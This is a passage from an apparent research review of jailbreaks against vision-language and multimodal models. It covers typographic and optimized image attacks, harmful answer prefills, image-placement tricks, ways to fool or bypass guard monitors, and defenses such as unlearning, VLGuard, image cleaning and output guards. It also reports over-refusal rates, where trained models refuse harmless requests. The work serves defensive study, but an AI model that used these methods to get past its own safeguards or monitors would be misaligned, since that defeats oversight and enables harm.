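The table also helps distinguish a gap in coverage from damage to earlier safety training. Zong and colleagues found 247 harmful samples in LLaVA's training data and retrained the model without them. This "Clean" version answered 22.5% of a set of harmful typed questions, compared with 26.5% for the original LLaVA and 9.5% for Vicuna, the text model LLaVA was built from. Vision training had therefore weakened refusals in text, and the harmful samples were only part of the reason. But this damage does not seem to fully explain FigStep, because repairing the text refusals hardly helped against it.

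Some of VLGuard's advantage may come from its subject matter rather than its images. The harmful requests about harmless images were typed, so text-only training might cover them if it included similar requests. Many of them ask for things like personal details about people in a photograph, which may not be labeled as harmful in ordinary safety examples.

The drop to zero on FigStep may also overstate how well the model reads the pictures. FigStep puts the same neutral instruction next to every picture, so a model could score zero by refusing whenever that instruction comes with a picture, regardless of the picture's content. In one published example, the picture was about recruiting terrorists, but the trained model's refusal described an illegal trade in human organs. Testing the model on harmless pictures in the same layout would show whether it had learned to recognize harmful writing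 or a suspicious format.

### Text-only training that reached pictures

Other researchers found that text alone could be enough. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, used unlearning, which trains a model away from harmful answers as well as towards refusals. They minimized

L = −½ L(harmful answer) + L(refusal) + D.

The first term measures how unlikely the model is to give a harmful answer to a harmful request, and the second measures how unlikely it is to refuse the same request. The minus sign rewards the model for making the harmful answer less likely. D measures how much the trained model's answers to harmless requests differ from the original model's. The researchers trained the language model on text alone and left the image encoder and projector unchanged.

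They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on two sets of image attacks. *Jailbreak in Pieces* combines perturbed images with harmless-looking text, and miniJailbreakV draws on several kinds of attack. They used an automatic classifier to judge the answers. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Training | *Jailbreak in Pieces* | miniJailbreakV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 37.5 |
| Text-only unlearning | 7.5 | 1.8 |
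| Unlearning on FigStep pictures | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on FigStep pictures | 61.1 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on varied image attacks | 7.9 | 6.8 |

Text-only unlearning did best and took about a sixth as long as training with images. Fine-tuning on FigStep pictures barely helped against other attacks, so safety examples that include images are not enough if they are too narrow. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the range of harmful content matters more than whether the examples include images.

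The contrast with Zong and colleagues' text-only training is sharpest on FigStep. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied the same unlearning method to the same version of LLaVA and cut the share of FigStep pictures it answered from 86% to 1%. Text-only fine-tuning had lowered that share only from 90.4% to 87.0%.

One likely reason is that unlearning acts on the model's answers. If a model becomes less likely to write instructions for a crime, the format of the request matters less. Balaji and colleagues found that LLaVA's internal states on harmful pictures stayed nearly the same after unlearning, with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 means no change. The training seems to have changed how the model used those states, which fits the earlier evidence that models hold relevant information about a picture without using it to refuse.

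The ordinary examples may matter too. Zong and colleagues mixed their text-only safety data with 5,000 examples from LLaVA's own training, many of which pair an image with a helpful answer. A model trained on that mixture could learn to refuse harmful text but answer whenever there is an image. In the unlearning studies, all the ordinary examples were text, so nothing taught the model to treat images differently. Neither group tested this explanation, but changing only the ordinary examples would be an easy way to do so.

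### Restyled pictures

The success on FigStep did not extend to pictures in other styles. Balaji and colleagues made new pictures of harmful writing in 11 styles and showed them to three models that had undergone text-only unlearning. The models did not refuse 57.7% to 69.2% of the pictures. The safety classifier Llama Guard 4 found harmful content in 16.3% to 39.4% of the responses.

These measures differ widely because each errs in a different way. Counting everything except stock refusal phrases treats broken or repetitive text as a success. Llama Guard avoids that error but misses subtle compliance. It missed 49% of the responses that people had judged harmful, and 74% of those written after unlearning, though the shared sample contained only 15 harmful responses of the second kind. The true rate is therefore probably well above Llama Guard's figures.

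Balaji and colleagues take this as evidence that unlearning is shallow, changing how a model tends to respond without erasing the underlying knowledge. That is plausible, but the test does not isolate the effect of pictures. The styles included role-play, other languages and obfuscation, which change the wording of a request as well as its appearance. Without typed versions of the same requests, we cannot tell whether the unlearning failed on new pictures or on new phrasing. The results also do not include the success rate of these pictures before unlearning.

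The paper's proposed remedy, CrossInf, looks for the parts of the language model through which training in one format most affects the other, and applies unlearning only to those parts. Llama Guard then found no harmful responses to the restyled pictures. But LLaVA still failed to refuse 47.1% of them, even with the settings that worked best on this test. With the settings chosen for the paper's other experiments, LLaVA failed to refuse 62.5%, and InstructBLIP failed to refuse 63.5%, slightly more than the 57.7% with ordinary unlearning. Llama Guard misses so much after unlearning that its score of zero is weak evidence that the weakness is gone.

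Safety training carried over less completely in the other direction, from images to text. After unlearning on image attacks, LLaVA's rate of harmful answers to typed requests on the same subjects fell from 36.1% to 13.9%, as classified by Llama Guard. InstructBLIP's rate fell from 15.3% to 2.8%. Training only the image encoder or the connecting component had no effect on answers to typed requests, since typed text does not pass through either.

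### Guard models and input types they never saw

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and screen its inputs with a separate guard model. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, trained such models to label text, images, video and audio as safe or unsafe and to explain each decision. They repeated the training four times, leaving out a different input type each time, and tested each guard on the type left out of its training.

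They scored the guards with F1, a measure that penalizes both missed harm and false alarms. If P is the share of flagged inputs that are really harmful and R the share of harmful inputs that the guard flags, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

| Input type | F1 when included in training | F1 when left out | Accuracy when included | Accuracy when left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
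| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 | 79.0 | 77.1 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 | 85.1 | 80.0 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 | 92.2 | 90.2 |

Leaving out an input type lowered performance by at most 5.1 points on either measure. The published F1 averages, 81.8 and 79.4, omit audio. Including audio lowers them to 77.5 and 75.8 and narrows the gap from 2.4 points to 1.7.

On images, the guard's base model had an F1 of 56.3 before this training. Training with images raised it by 22.0 points, and training without them raised it by 20.5, more than nine-tenths as much. This is hard to reconcile with the view that safety training has to cover each format separately.

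The types left out were not entirely new, however. A guard trained on video has in effect been trained on many images, and part of the audio test consisted of text requests read out by a speech synthesizer. Zhu and colleagues found that leaving text out of the training made the guard worse on those spoken requests. This supports the idea that safety training on text carries over to speech. But because the test includes these requests, it measures how the guard handles spoken words more than how it handles tone or background sounds. On recordings labeled for toxic speech, even the fully trained 7B guard reached an F1 of only 43.7.

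Training the guard on labels alone made it less accurate than the untrained model on two tests where harm came from combining formats, one pairing video with text and the other audio with text. Adding explanations to the training improved its accuracy on both. A guard trained only on labels may learn to spot signs of danger within a single format but miss harm that depends on two together.

The experiment shows that the ability to recognize harm can spread between formats, but labeling a harmful input is different from refusing it. The chat model behind the guard might still answer anything the guard lets through. The tests also did not include a search for inputs that fool the guard.

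### A new search after safety training

Safety training helped much less against optimized images. Zong and colleagues used the search method developed by Qi and colleagues to optimize images separately against the original LLaVA and each of the two versions trained with VLGuard. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations in the sentence-opening test.

| Model | Ordinary picture | Optimized picture |
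|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0 | 49.1 |
| VLGuard, mixed in | 19.3 | 41.5 |
| VLGuard, extra round | 15.2 | 37.9 |

VLGuard cut the toxic rate by at least half when the picture was ordinary, but by only 15% to 23% when it was optimized. With an optimized picture, the trained models produced toxic language about as often as the untrained model did under no attack. The same training completely stopped FigStep, a fixed picture attack, but left most of the effect of newly optimized pictures, though this test measures toxic language, not compliance with harmful requests.

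The researchers also tried a text-only search, in which another language model kept rewriting a request until LLaVA complied. Its success rate fell from 62% to 20% with VLGuard mixed in and to 34% with the extra round, and the average number of queries rose from about 16 to 21. Both searches adapt to the model they attack, and both kept working to some extent. Because the second search used no images, this result fits the optimization explanation better than it fits a gap in image coverage.

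Text-only unlearning has not been tested as hard. Chakraborty and colleagues used existing perturbed images from *Jailbreak in Pieces* and did not search for new ones against the retrained model. Their result shows that unlearning stopped those images from working, but an attacker with the new weights might find others that do.

### Cleaning the image

Another approach tries to destroy the optimized pattern before the model sees it. Qi and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image and then uses an image generator to reconstruct a natural-looking picture. If x is the image and η random noise, the generator starts from

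√(1 − s²) x + s η,

where s sets the amount of noise. The hope is that the noise will drown out the attack and the generator will restore the rest. MiniGPT-4 produced toxic continuations 34.8% of the time with an ordinary picture. The table gives the rates with four optimized images, before and after cleaning.

| Largest change allowed in the optimized image | No cleaning | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 |
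|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6 | 49.8 | 37.5 | 48.1 |
| 32/255 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 32.7 | 36.1 |
| 64/255 | 67.2 | 29.9 | 37.1 | 39.3 |
| No limit | 66.0 | 33.8 | 32.8 | 31.0 |

At the middle noise level, every rate came within three percentage points of the ordinary one. The image with the smallest changes kept most of its effect at two of the three levels, so Qi and colleagues are too generous in describing all three as effective. Oddly, this least altered image was the hardest to clean, which may be a quirk of that image.

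Even so, cleaning affected optimized images and FigStep pictures differently. FigStep pictures still worked with noise added, while optimized images depend on fine detail that noise and reconstruction can remove.

These images were not designed to survive the cleaning step, and Qi and colleagues warn that the defense might fail against an attacker who searches for one that does. The defense also protects only models that a developer hosts, because anyone running an open model can skip the cleaning. Even perfect cleaning would only lower MiniGPT-4's rate of toxic outputs to its ordinary level of about a third.

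### Training against the search itself

Adversarial training addresses an adaptive attacker more directly by putting the search inside the training. For a model with weights W, an image x and a desired answer y, it looks for the weights that minimize the average of

max L(W, x + δ, y), over every change δ no larger than ε.

L is high when the model is unlikely to give the desired answer. At each training step, the developer searches for the change that raises L the most, then adjusts the weights to lower L under that change. A ten-step search adds roughly ten passes through the model to each training step.

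In 2023, Qi and colleagues judged that adversarial training required too much computation for large language models. They also pointed out that adversarial training and related defenses mostly assume a fixed list of classes, while a chat model can write anything. Their third objection was that the training protects only against changes up to the limit ε, which an attacker is free to exceed. This objection is harder to overcome with more computing power.

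Training against harmful internal states avoids having to choose a limit on the image. Rando and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers, a text-only defense of this kind, on Chameleon. Their results are the best sign so far that a defense learned from text can resist optimized images, though the defended model often produced gibberish of little use to anyone.

### The cost in over-refusal

A model that refuses everything would pass every safety test described here, so the gains mean little without a measure of over-refusal. The unlearning studies did not report one. They checked that the models could still answer ordinary questions, such as what a photograph shows, but few models would refuse those.

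Zong and colleagues tested for over-refusal with 250 harmless typed questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The original LLaVA refused 8.8% of them, the version with VLGuard mixed in refused 17.6%, and the version with the extra round refused 19.2%. Vicuna had refused 26.0% before vision training, so some of the increase restored caution that the model had lost. The extra round needed ordinary examples, because with VLGuard alone the model refused 58.4% of the questions. Adding text-only ordinary examples lowered the rate to 18.9%, about the same as adding ones with images.

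None of those questions came with an image, and adding one can make the model refuse harmless requests more often. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of LLaVA, Clean and Mixed, the second of which had VLGuard mixed into its training data. A blank image had made Clean refuse less, but it made Mixed refuse more. Mixed's refusal rate rose from 87.2% to 95.4% on harmful requests and from 56.8% to 71.9% on harmless ones. Neutral filler text barely changed Mixed's threshold for refusing. According to Zhang and colleagues, Ding and colleagues had also found that a white image raised refusals after training on VLGuard.

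A likely reason is that every refusal in VLGuard came with an image. The model may have learned to treat any image as a reason to refuse, which would explain why a blank image has this effect. VLGuard does contain harmless images with answers, but only about one such example for every two refusals.

A signal detection analysis of the published refusal rates suggests that VLGuard lowered the model's threshold for refusing these requests without making it any better at telling harmful ones from harmless ones. The threshold fell from 0.25 to −0.65 for typed requests and from 1.10 to −1.13 with a blank image. Sensitivity was 0.97 for Mixed and 1.11 for Clean on typed requests, and 1.11 and 1.12 with a blank image. The comparison is imperfect because Clean's training data also left out the harmful samples that Mixed's still contained. The harmful and harmless requests were also chosen to be hard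 to tell apart. On VLGuard's own pictures, the trained model refused nearly all the harmful requests and remained as helpful as before on the harmless ones.

D'Incà and colleagues' steering method kept refusals of safe pictures low by first removing the general effect of having an image. VLGuard training seems to have strengthened that effect. Mixed's refusal rate on harmless typed requests was 36 percentage points higher than Clean's, and the gap was 67 points when a blank image was attached.

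## What follows for the depth of safety training and for new input types?

People who call safety training "shallow" can mean at least three things. One is token depth, which is how far into an answer the training changes what a model writes. Another is breadth, which is how well refusals hold when the same request arrives in different forms. A third is robustness to search, which is how well refusals hold against an attacker who looks for an input that breaks them. A cross-modal jailbreak with an ordinary picture is evidence about breadth, while one with an optimized picture is evidence about robustness to search. The best-known finding on shallowness is about token depth in text-only models.

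### The first words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the base models that developers had trained them from. They gave both a harmful request x and a harmful answer y, and at each position k in the answer measured

KL[ P_chat(next token | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(next token | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ],

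the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, it was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Safety training had mainly changed how answers begin.

Changing the beginning is often enough, because a base model already knows how a refusal continues. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 requests. When the researchers started its answers with a stock refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. If h₁ is the first token of a harmful answer, the probability of the whole answer is

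P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of the answer | x, h₁).

Training can bring this product close to zero by reducing only the first factor. The second factor may stay close to 1, and then anything that gets the answer started brings back the harmful behavior.

Qi, Panda and colleagues then deepened the safety training of Llama 2 7B Chat, using 256 harmful requests. In about half of the training examples, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

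| Attack | Original model | Deepened model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer started with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Answer started with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Optimized text, same requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimized text, another set of requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |

Safety training is shallow partly because ordinary training data contain no refusals that follow a harmful beginning. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add that the later tokens of a refusal give a weaker training signal. When a model gives the correct next token a probability p, the signal on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, and a base model can predict the rest of a refusal fairly well after "I cannot". In the two base models they measured, p rose sharply after the first few tokens but only to around 0.5,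 so the later tokens still give a substantial signal. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallow training to stronger signals at early positions, but says these signals are stronger because early tokens depend on shorter chains of earlier ones.

Developers can change token depth. The training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did between token positions 20 and 100, averaged over three models. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment before it decides how to respond, and the effect of training is spread across that assessment rather than concentrated in the opening words.

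Deeper safety training also has limits. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) started answers with much longer harmful passages. After 500 harmful tokens, a version of Gemma 2 9B with deepened training refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the set, while the ordinary version refused almost none. Refusals learned after short harmful passages carried over only partly to long ones, which is itself a failure to generalize. Lyu and colleagues also found that a model can turn to a harmful answer after it has begun to refuse.

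Yet the models' internal states still contained information about the harm. Partway through an answer, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn and applied a simple classifier to the model's state at that point. The classifier caught nearly all harmful answers, even after 2,500 tokens. This is limited evidence of judgment, because the harmful text was already in the model's context by then. After the request but before the model began its answer, the states for harmful and harmless conversations were much harder to tell apart.

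In reasoning models, it is less clear what counts as the opening of a response, because they write out their thinking before they answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes earlier work in which many poorly aligned reasoning models recognized a harmful request and leaned towards refusing for most of their thinking, but this tendency dropped sharply just before the answer began.

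### Does token depth affect breadth or robustness to search?

Low token depth does not imply low breadth. A model whose training affected only its opening words could still open with a refusal to requests in any format. Most refusals in *VoxSafeBench* carried over from text to speech, which is compatible with low token depth. Conversely, a model that has learned to recover after beginning a harmful answer in typed conversations might never start to refuse a harmful request disguised in a picture.

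The two interact, however. When D'Incà and colleagues used refusal directions from text to strengthen refusals of pictures and videos, they steered only the first generated token, because it largely determines what follows. This produced large gains, so the opening of an answer seems to govern refusals of pictures and videos as well. If a model has low token depth, the rest of its answer is unlikely to correct a picture's effect on the opening. Deeper training could therefore limit the damage from a gap in breadth without closing it.

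The link with search is more direct, because many inputs are optimized only to produce an agreeable opening. If that were all they did, they should work no better than a harmful opening supplied by the researchers. On the original Llama 2, optimized inputs succeeded 36.5% of the time, while supplied openings succeeded at least 42.1% of the time. On the deepened model, supplied openings of up to 40 tokens succeeded at most 4.5% of the time, but optimized text still succeeded on 18.4% of the same requests. The optimized text stays in the input while the model writes, so it may continue to influence the answer after the opening. The comparison also favors the defense against supplied openings, because they closely resemble its training examples.

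The token depth of safety training thus explains part of a model's weakness to search-based attacks, at least in text. Qi, Panda and colleagues did not test images. The closest image result is the drop that Rando and colleagues saw with Circuit Breakers, which also targets the production of harmful answers.

### From format-bound refusals to shallow training

Results on cross-modal jailbreaks often lead to a general conclusion about safety training. The argument runs roughly as follows:

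1. A model refuses a harmful request in text but answers it in another format that it can read.
2. The request is equally harmful in both formats, so the refusal depends on the format.
3. A model that had learned to refuse harmful requests as such would refuse them in every format it understands.
4. Safety training has therefore taught the model only to react to familiar-looking inputs, and is shallow.

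*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) supports the conclusion on different grounds. It argues that safety training only makes existing refusal patterns more likely and does not remove the model's ability to write harmful content, so refusals are unlikely to extend to attacks unlike those in training.

The first step holds for some models and attacks but not in general. Azulay and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pictures over matched text, and plain speech often makes little difference.

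*Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images* (Shayegani, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence for the second step, because its experiment rearranged the parts of the input without changing the request or the image. Moving the image to an unusual position raised the rate of harmful answers, as judged by a safety classifier, from 1.4% to 51.0% on Phi-3.5-vision and from 6.2% to 31.7% on Qwen2-VL. A picture of flowers had nearly the same effect as a picture of firearms. Refusals in these models clearly depended on something other than the harm in the request.

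The remedy's success in tests is evidence against a pessimistic reading of this result. Shayegani and colleagues trained the language-model part of each system on harmful and harmless requests in eight arrangements, without changing the image encoder or projector. Across the seven arrangements that differed from a plain typed request, the average share of responses without a stock refusal phrase fell from 75.0% to 2.6% on LLaVA, from 47.4% to 2.3% on Phi and from 21.3% to zero on Qwen. The models still answered most harmless requests. But the tests used the same eight arrangements as the training, so the models may have learned to ignore those particular changes but not changes in arrangement generally.

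The argument is weakest in the move from the third step to the fourth. A model can represent what makes a request harmful and still fail to refuse it, because an unfamiliar format does not activate refusal strongly enough. In that case, safety training has taught the model more than a reaction to familiar inputs, but what it learned does not always affect its answer.

The evidence of shared internal structure fits this possibility. Li and colleagues found that silencing neurons involved in refusing harmful text also weakened refusals of harmful pictures. Four of their ten models were trained on text and images together rather than on text first, and these models also lacked a comparable group of neurons for pictures. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, found that safety against plainly harmful text and safety against harm that arises only from combining text with an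 image do not rely on independent mechanisms.

Studies suggest that some languages share a model's refusal mechanism more fully than others. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested whether a refusal direction found in one language controls refusals in others. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the tests on a version of Qwen2.5 and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Directions from languages in which the model was at least partly safe transferred broadly, but those from languages in which it was mostly unsafe did not reliably control refusals in any language tested. By analogy, a model might connect a new input type to its existing refusals only as well as it has learned to relate that input to text.

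Shared structure does not prove that safety training is deep, either. If refusals in every format depend on the same small part of a model, damage to that part weakens all of them. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts that localized components control some refusals in particular models, but denies that this shows safety as a whole is "merely an appended filter".

The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that refusals in some models depend too much on the form of the input. It does not establish that these models learned nothing general about harm.

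### Does adversarial vulnerability reveal anything about depth?

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from optimized inputs. They argue that adversarial vulnerability is a general property of neural networks and has no bearing on how well a model learned to refuse. Image classifiers that recognize ordinary photographs very accurately still fail on adversarial examples, and these failures do not show that the classifiers learned nothing about cats or dogs. By their reasoning, an optimized image that defeats a refusal should not show that safety training was shallow either.

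Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, challenge the idea that such failures are unrelated to what a network learned. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number. Let y be +1 or −1, depending on the image's class. A feature is useful for some ρ > 0 if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

which means that it tends to point to the right class. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each image:

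E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A feature can pass the first test but fail the second, so that it helps a network classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class with changes too small for a person to notice. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not penalize the use of such features.

Ilyas and colleagues adjusted photographs slightly until a classifier assigned each one to a different class, then relabeled each image with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looked full of mistakes, such as a dog labeled as a cat. Yet a new network trained only on these images did well on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs. The small adjustments must therefore have contained real information about the classes. In a second experiment, they removed most of the information that an adversarially trained network did not use.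 Ordinary training on the remaining data produced a network that was both fairly accurate and fairly robust.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of these results, points out that people can sometimes see the information. In the experiments it describes, people could often guess which label a computer would give an adversarial image.

But not every adversarial example exploits useful features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Nakkiran, constructed some that do not, and that a new network trained on them learns nothing general. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs and describes them as blind spots in one set of weights.

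This distinction affects what a successful attack shows about refusal training. If a model learned to refuse partly from brittle cues that were common in harmful training requests, an optimized input that removes or reverses those cues would reveal what the model had relied on, and would be evidence about the quality of its safety training. An adversarial bug would be much weaker evidence, since it could also affect a model that had learned the right cues.

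Transfer between models offers some evidence on which of these is at work. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer between classifiers to different networks learning similar useful features from similar data. Images optimized to jailbreak one vision-language model rarely jailbreak another, which makes them look more like bugs. But differences between projectors could also stop an image from transferring, even if the language models relied on the same brittle cues. Optimized text does not pass through a projector and transfers more often, so some of it may exploit cues that several models share.

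A version of the relabeling experiment could test this for refusals. Researchers could adjust each of a set of harmful and harmless pictures towards refusal or compliance, chosen at random, then train another model to give the response each picture was adjusted towards. If that model learned to refuse ordinary harmful pictures, the adjustments must have contained useful information about harm. If nothing it learned carried over to ordinary pictures, the adjustments would be closer to bugs.

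Vulnerability also reveals something about safety training, because how a model learned to refuse affects how often a search for working inputs succeeds. Deepening the safety training of Llama 2, for example, cut the success rate of optimized text from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests. One working input reveals little, because almost any network has some. It is much more informative to compare how much effort attackers need when they run the same search on differently trained models.

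### Forecasts for video, sensor data, tokens and vectors

The explanations lead to different predictions for input types that have little or no safety training specific to them. The table lists these predictions and the results that would count against them. Each test assumes that the model understands the input, because a model's answer to a request it misread does not show whether it would have refused the real one.

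| Input type | Generalization forecast | Result that would refute it | Optimization forecast | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Ordinary harmful clips get past refusals that hold for matched text | Without safety training on video, the model refuses clips as often as matched text | Ordinary clips do little, while optimized clips work at least as well as optimized images | Thorough searches fail on video although they succeed on images in the same model |
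| Sensor data | The model ignores readings that make a request dangerous | It heeds the readings as reliably as the same facts in words, without safety training on them | Risk grows with the number of values an attacker controls | Control over many thousands of values gives a search no advantage |
| Discrete-token inputs | Tokens from a new format get past refusals much as continuous inputs do | Refusals carry over to the new tokens but not to a continuous version of the same input | Searches cost more than on continuous inputs of similar capacity | Searches cost no more, with equally good methods for both |
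| Vectors passed between models | Ordinary harmful messages get through because no safety training covered them | The receiving model refuses them as often as typed messages | An attacker who controls the vectors can find a jailbreak quickly | Searches with full access to the receiving model fail |

The optimization forecast is at least as bad for video as for images. In the earlier linear example, the attacker's largest shift grew with the square root of the number of input values and was about 24 for a 224 by 224 color image. Sixteen such frames contain 16 times as many values, which raises the shift to about 97. The real increase could be much smaller, because models often compress or skip frames and the original score may also grow.

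The generalization account's prediction about video looks less certain. D'Incà and colleagues estimated their correction from still images alone, yet it also improved refusals of harmful videos, which suggests that models process both kinds of input in related ways. Videos whose harm becomes clear only from a sequence of events would be a better test than clips in which a single frame reveals it.

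Unlike pictures and speech, most sensor readings cannot express a request, but a high temperature reading might make an otherwise harmless instruction to a machine dangerous. The nearest evidence comes from speech, where some models ignored the fact that a voice was a child's or slurred, while text models acted on the same fact in writing. This evidence favors the generalization forecast. The optimization forecast depends on the sensor. The linear calculation gives a shift of only about 0.5 for 60 temperature readings, but about 20 for a laser scan with 100,000 distance measurements. An attacker who has to manipulate the physical surroundings will also have less control than one who can edit a file.

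The attacks on Chameleon showed that discrete tokens do not guarantee protection, so the main uncertainty is how much computation an attacker needs to find an input that works. A fair test would give the attacker about the same information capacity with discrete and continuous inputs. Otherwise, a continuous input might be easier to attack only because it holds more information.

Vectors passed directly between models are the most worrying case under the optimization explanation. A sender that can write any vector is not limited by an image encoder or a vocabulary, and Fort's experiments suggest how much control that provides. Laboratory attacks have already jailbroken language models by optimizing their input vectors, which is early evidence for this forecast. Such attacks normally don't transfer between models because their internal coordinates differ randomly. But models can exchange useful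 vectors only if they share coordinates or have a component that translates between them, and either arrangement could allow attacks to transfer.

For ordinary messages, the prediction about generalization depends on how closely the vectors resemble those that text produces. The bound that Chen, Yu and colleagues derived for speech would apply here too. If a message produces nearly the same states in the receiving model as it would in text, the model's refusal rate cannot differ much either.

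Models that accept several input types also have to handle combinations of them. Shayegani and colleagues warn that the number of possible arrangements grows rapidly as developers add formats. Three separate parts can appear in six orders, and five parts in 120. Developers cannot cover every combination if each needs its own safety examples. They may not need to if refusals share enough structure, but they would have to test unfamiliar combinations to confirm this.

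### Checking the answer

A developer can avoid part of this problem by checking what the model writes. Whether a request for dangerous instructions comes as text, a puzzle or a recording, the answer is often ordinary text. Azulay and colleagues tested a small guard model (0.6 billion parameters) on answers to their encoded pictures. It flagged most of the answers that complied and few of the refusals. Such a guard does not have to decode the picture, which reduces the need for safety-capability parity on the input side.

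If an attack succeeds with probability a on one attempt, and a guard catches a share t of the harmful answers, the remaining success rate is

a(1 − t).

The input format affects a, but it need not affect t if the harmful answers look alike. A guard that catches 95% of harmful answers would reduce a success rate of 90% to 4.5%. But if the guard's errors were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would get at least one harmful answer about 60% of the time. Repeated attempts would not help if the guard reliably caught every answer to a particular request.

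Real guards perform much better on some answers than on others. In tests by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 caught 91% to 95% of harmful answers after 500 tokens, when the harm was explicit and the guard could also read the typed request. In a set of responses that Balaji and colleagues collected, it missed about half of those that people considered harmful. It also wrongly flagged 13.2% of responses on a general-knowledge test and 6.7% on a programming test.

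Some answers cannot be judged without the input. "Yes, that should work" is harmless or dangerous depending on what the user's picture shows. A guard that checks the answer would have to understand the picture too, so protection would again depend on the type of input. This is most likely to matter for requests that become dangerous only when a model combines the text with an image or a sound.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues note that a guard that waits for the full answer may flag it after the user has received harmful text. Holding back the answer until the check is finished avoids this but slows the service. Their method checks the model's internal state at intervals while it writes, and it reduced the average success rate of several text-based attacks to below 3%. The method doesn't rely on a list of input formats, but they tested it on typed requests, so its performance on images and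 sound is unknown.

Attackers can also target the guard. Qi, Panda and colleagues point out that monitoring inputs and outputs is only as reliable as the monitor, which can itself be jailbroken. An attacker might ask the model to disguise its answer, as in the Base64 attacks on GPT-4, or search for an input that makes the answer both harmful and hard to detect. Anyone who runs an open model can remove an external guard.

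Output checks also require output they can read. A guard for text cannot directly assess a generated picture, a tone of voice or a robot's movement, so generalization is a separate question for each new output type. When one model sends vectors to another, there may be no text to check until the receiving model has acted on the message.
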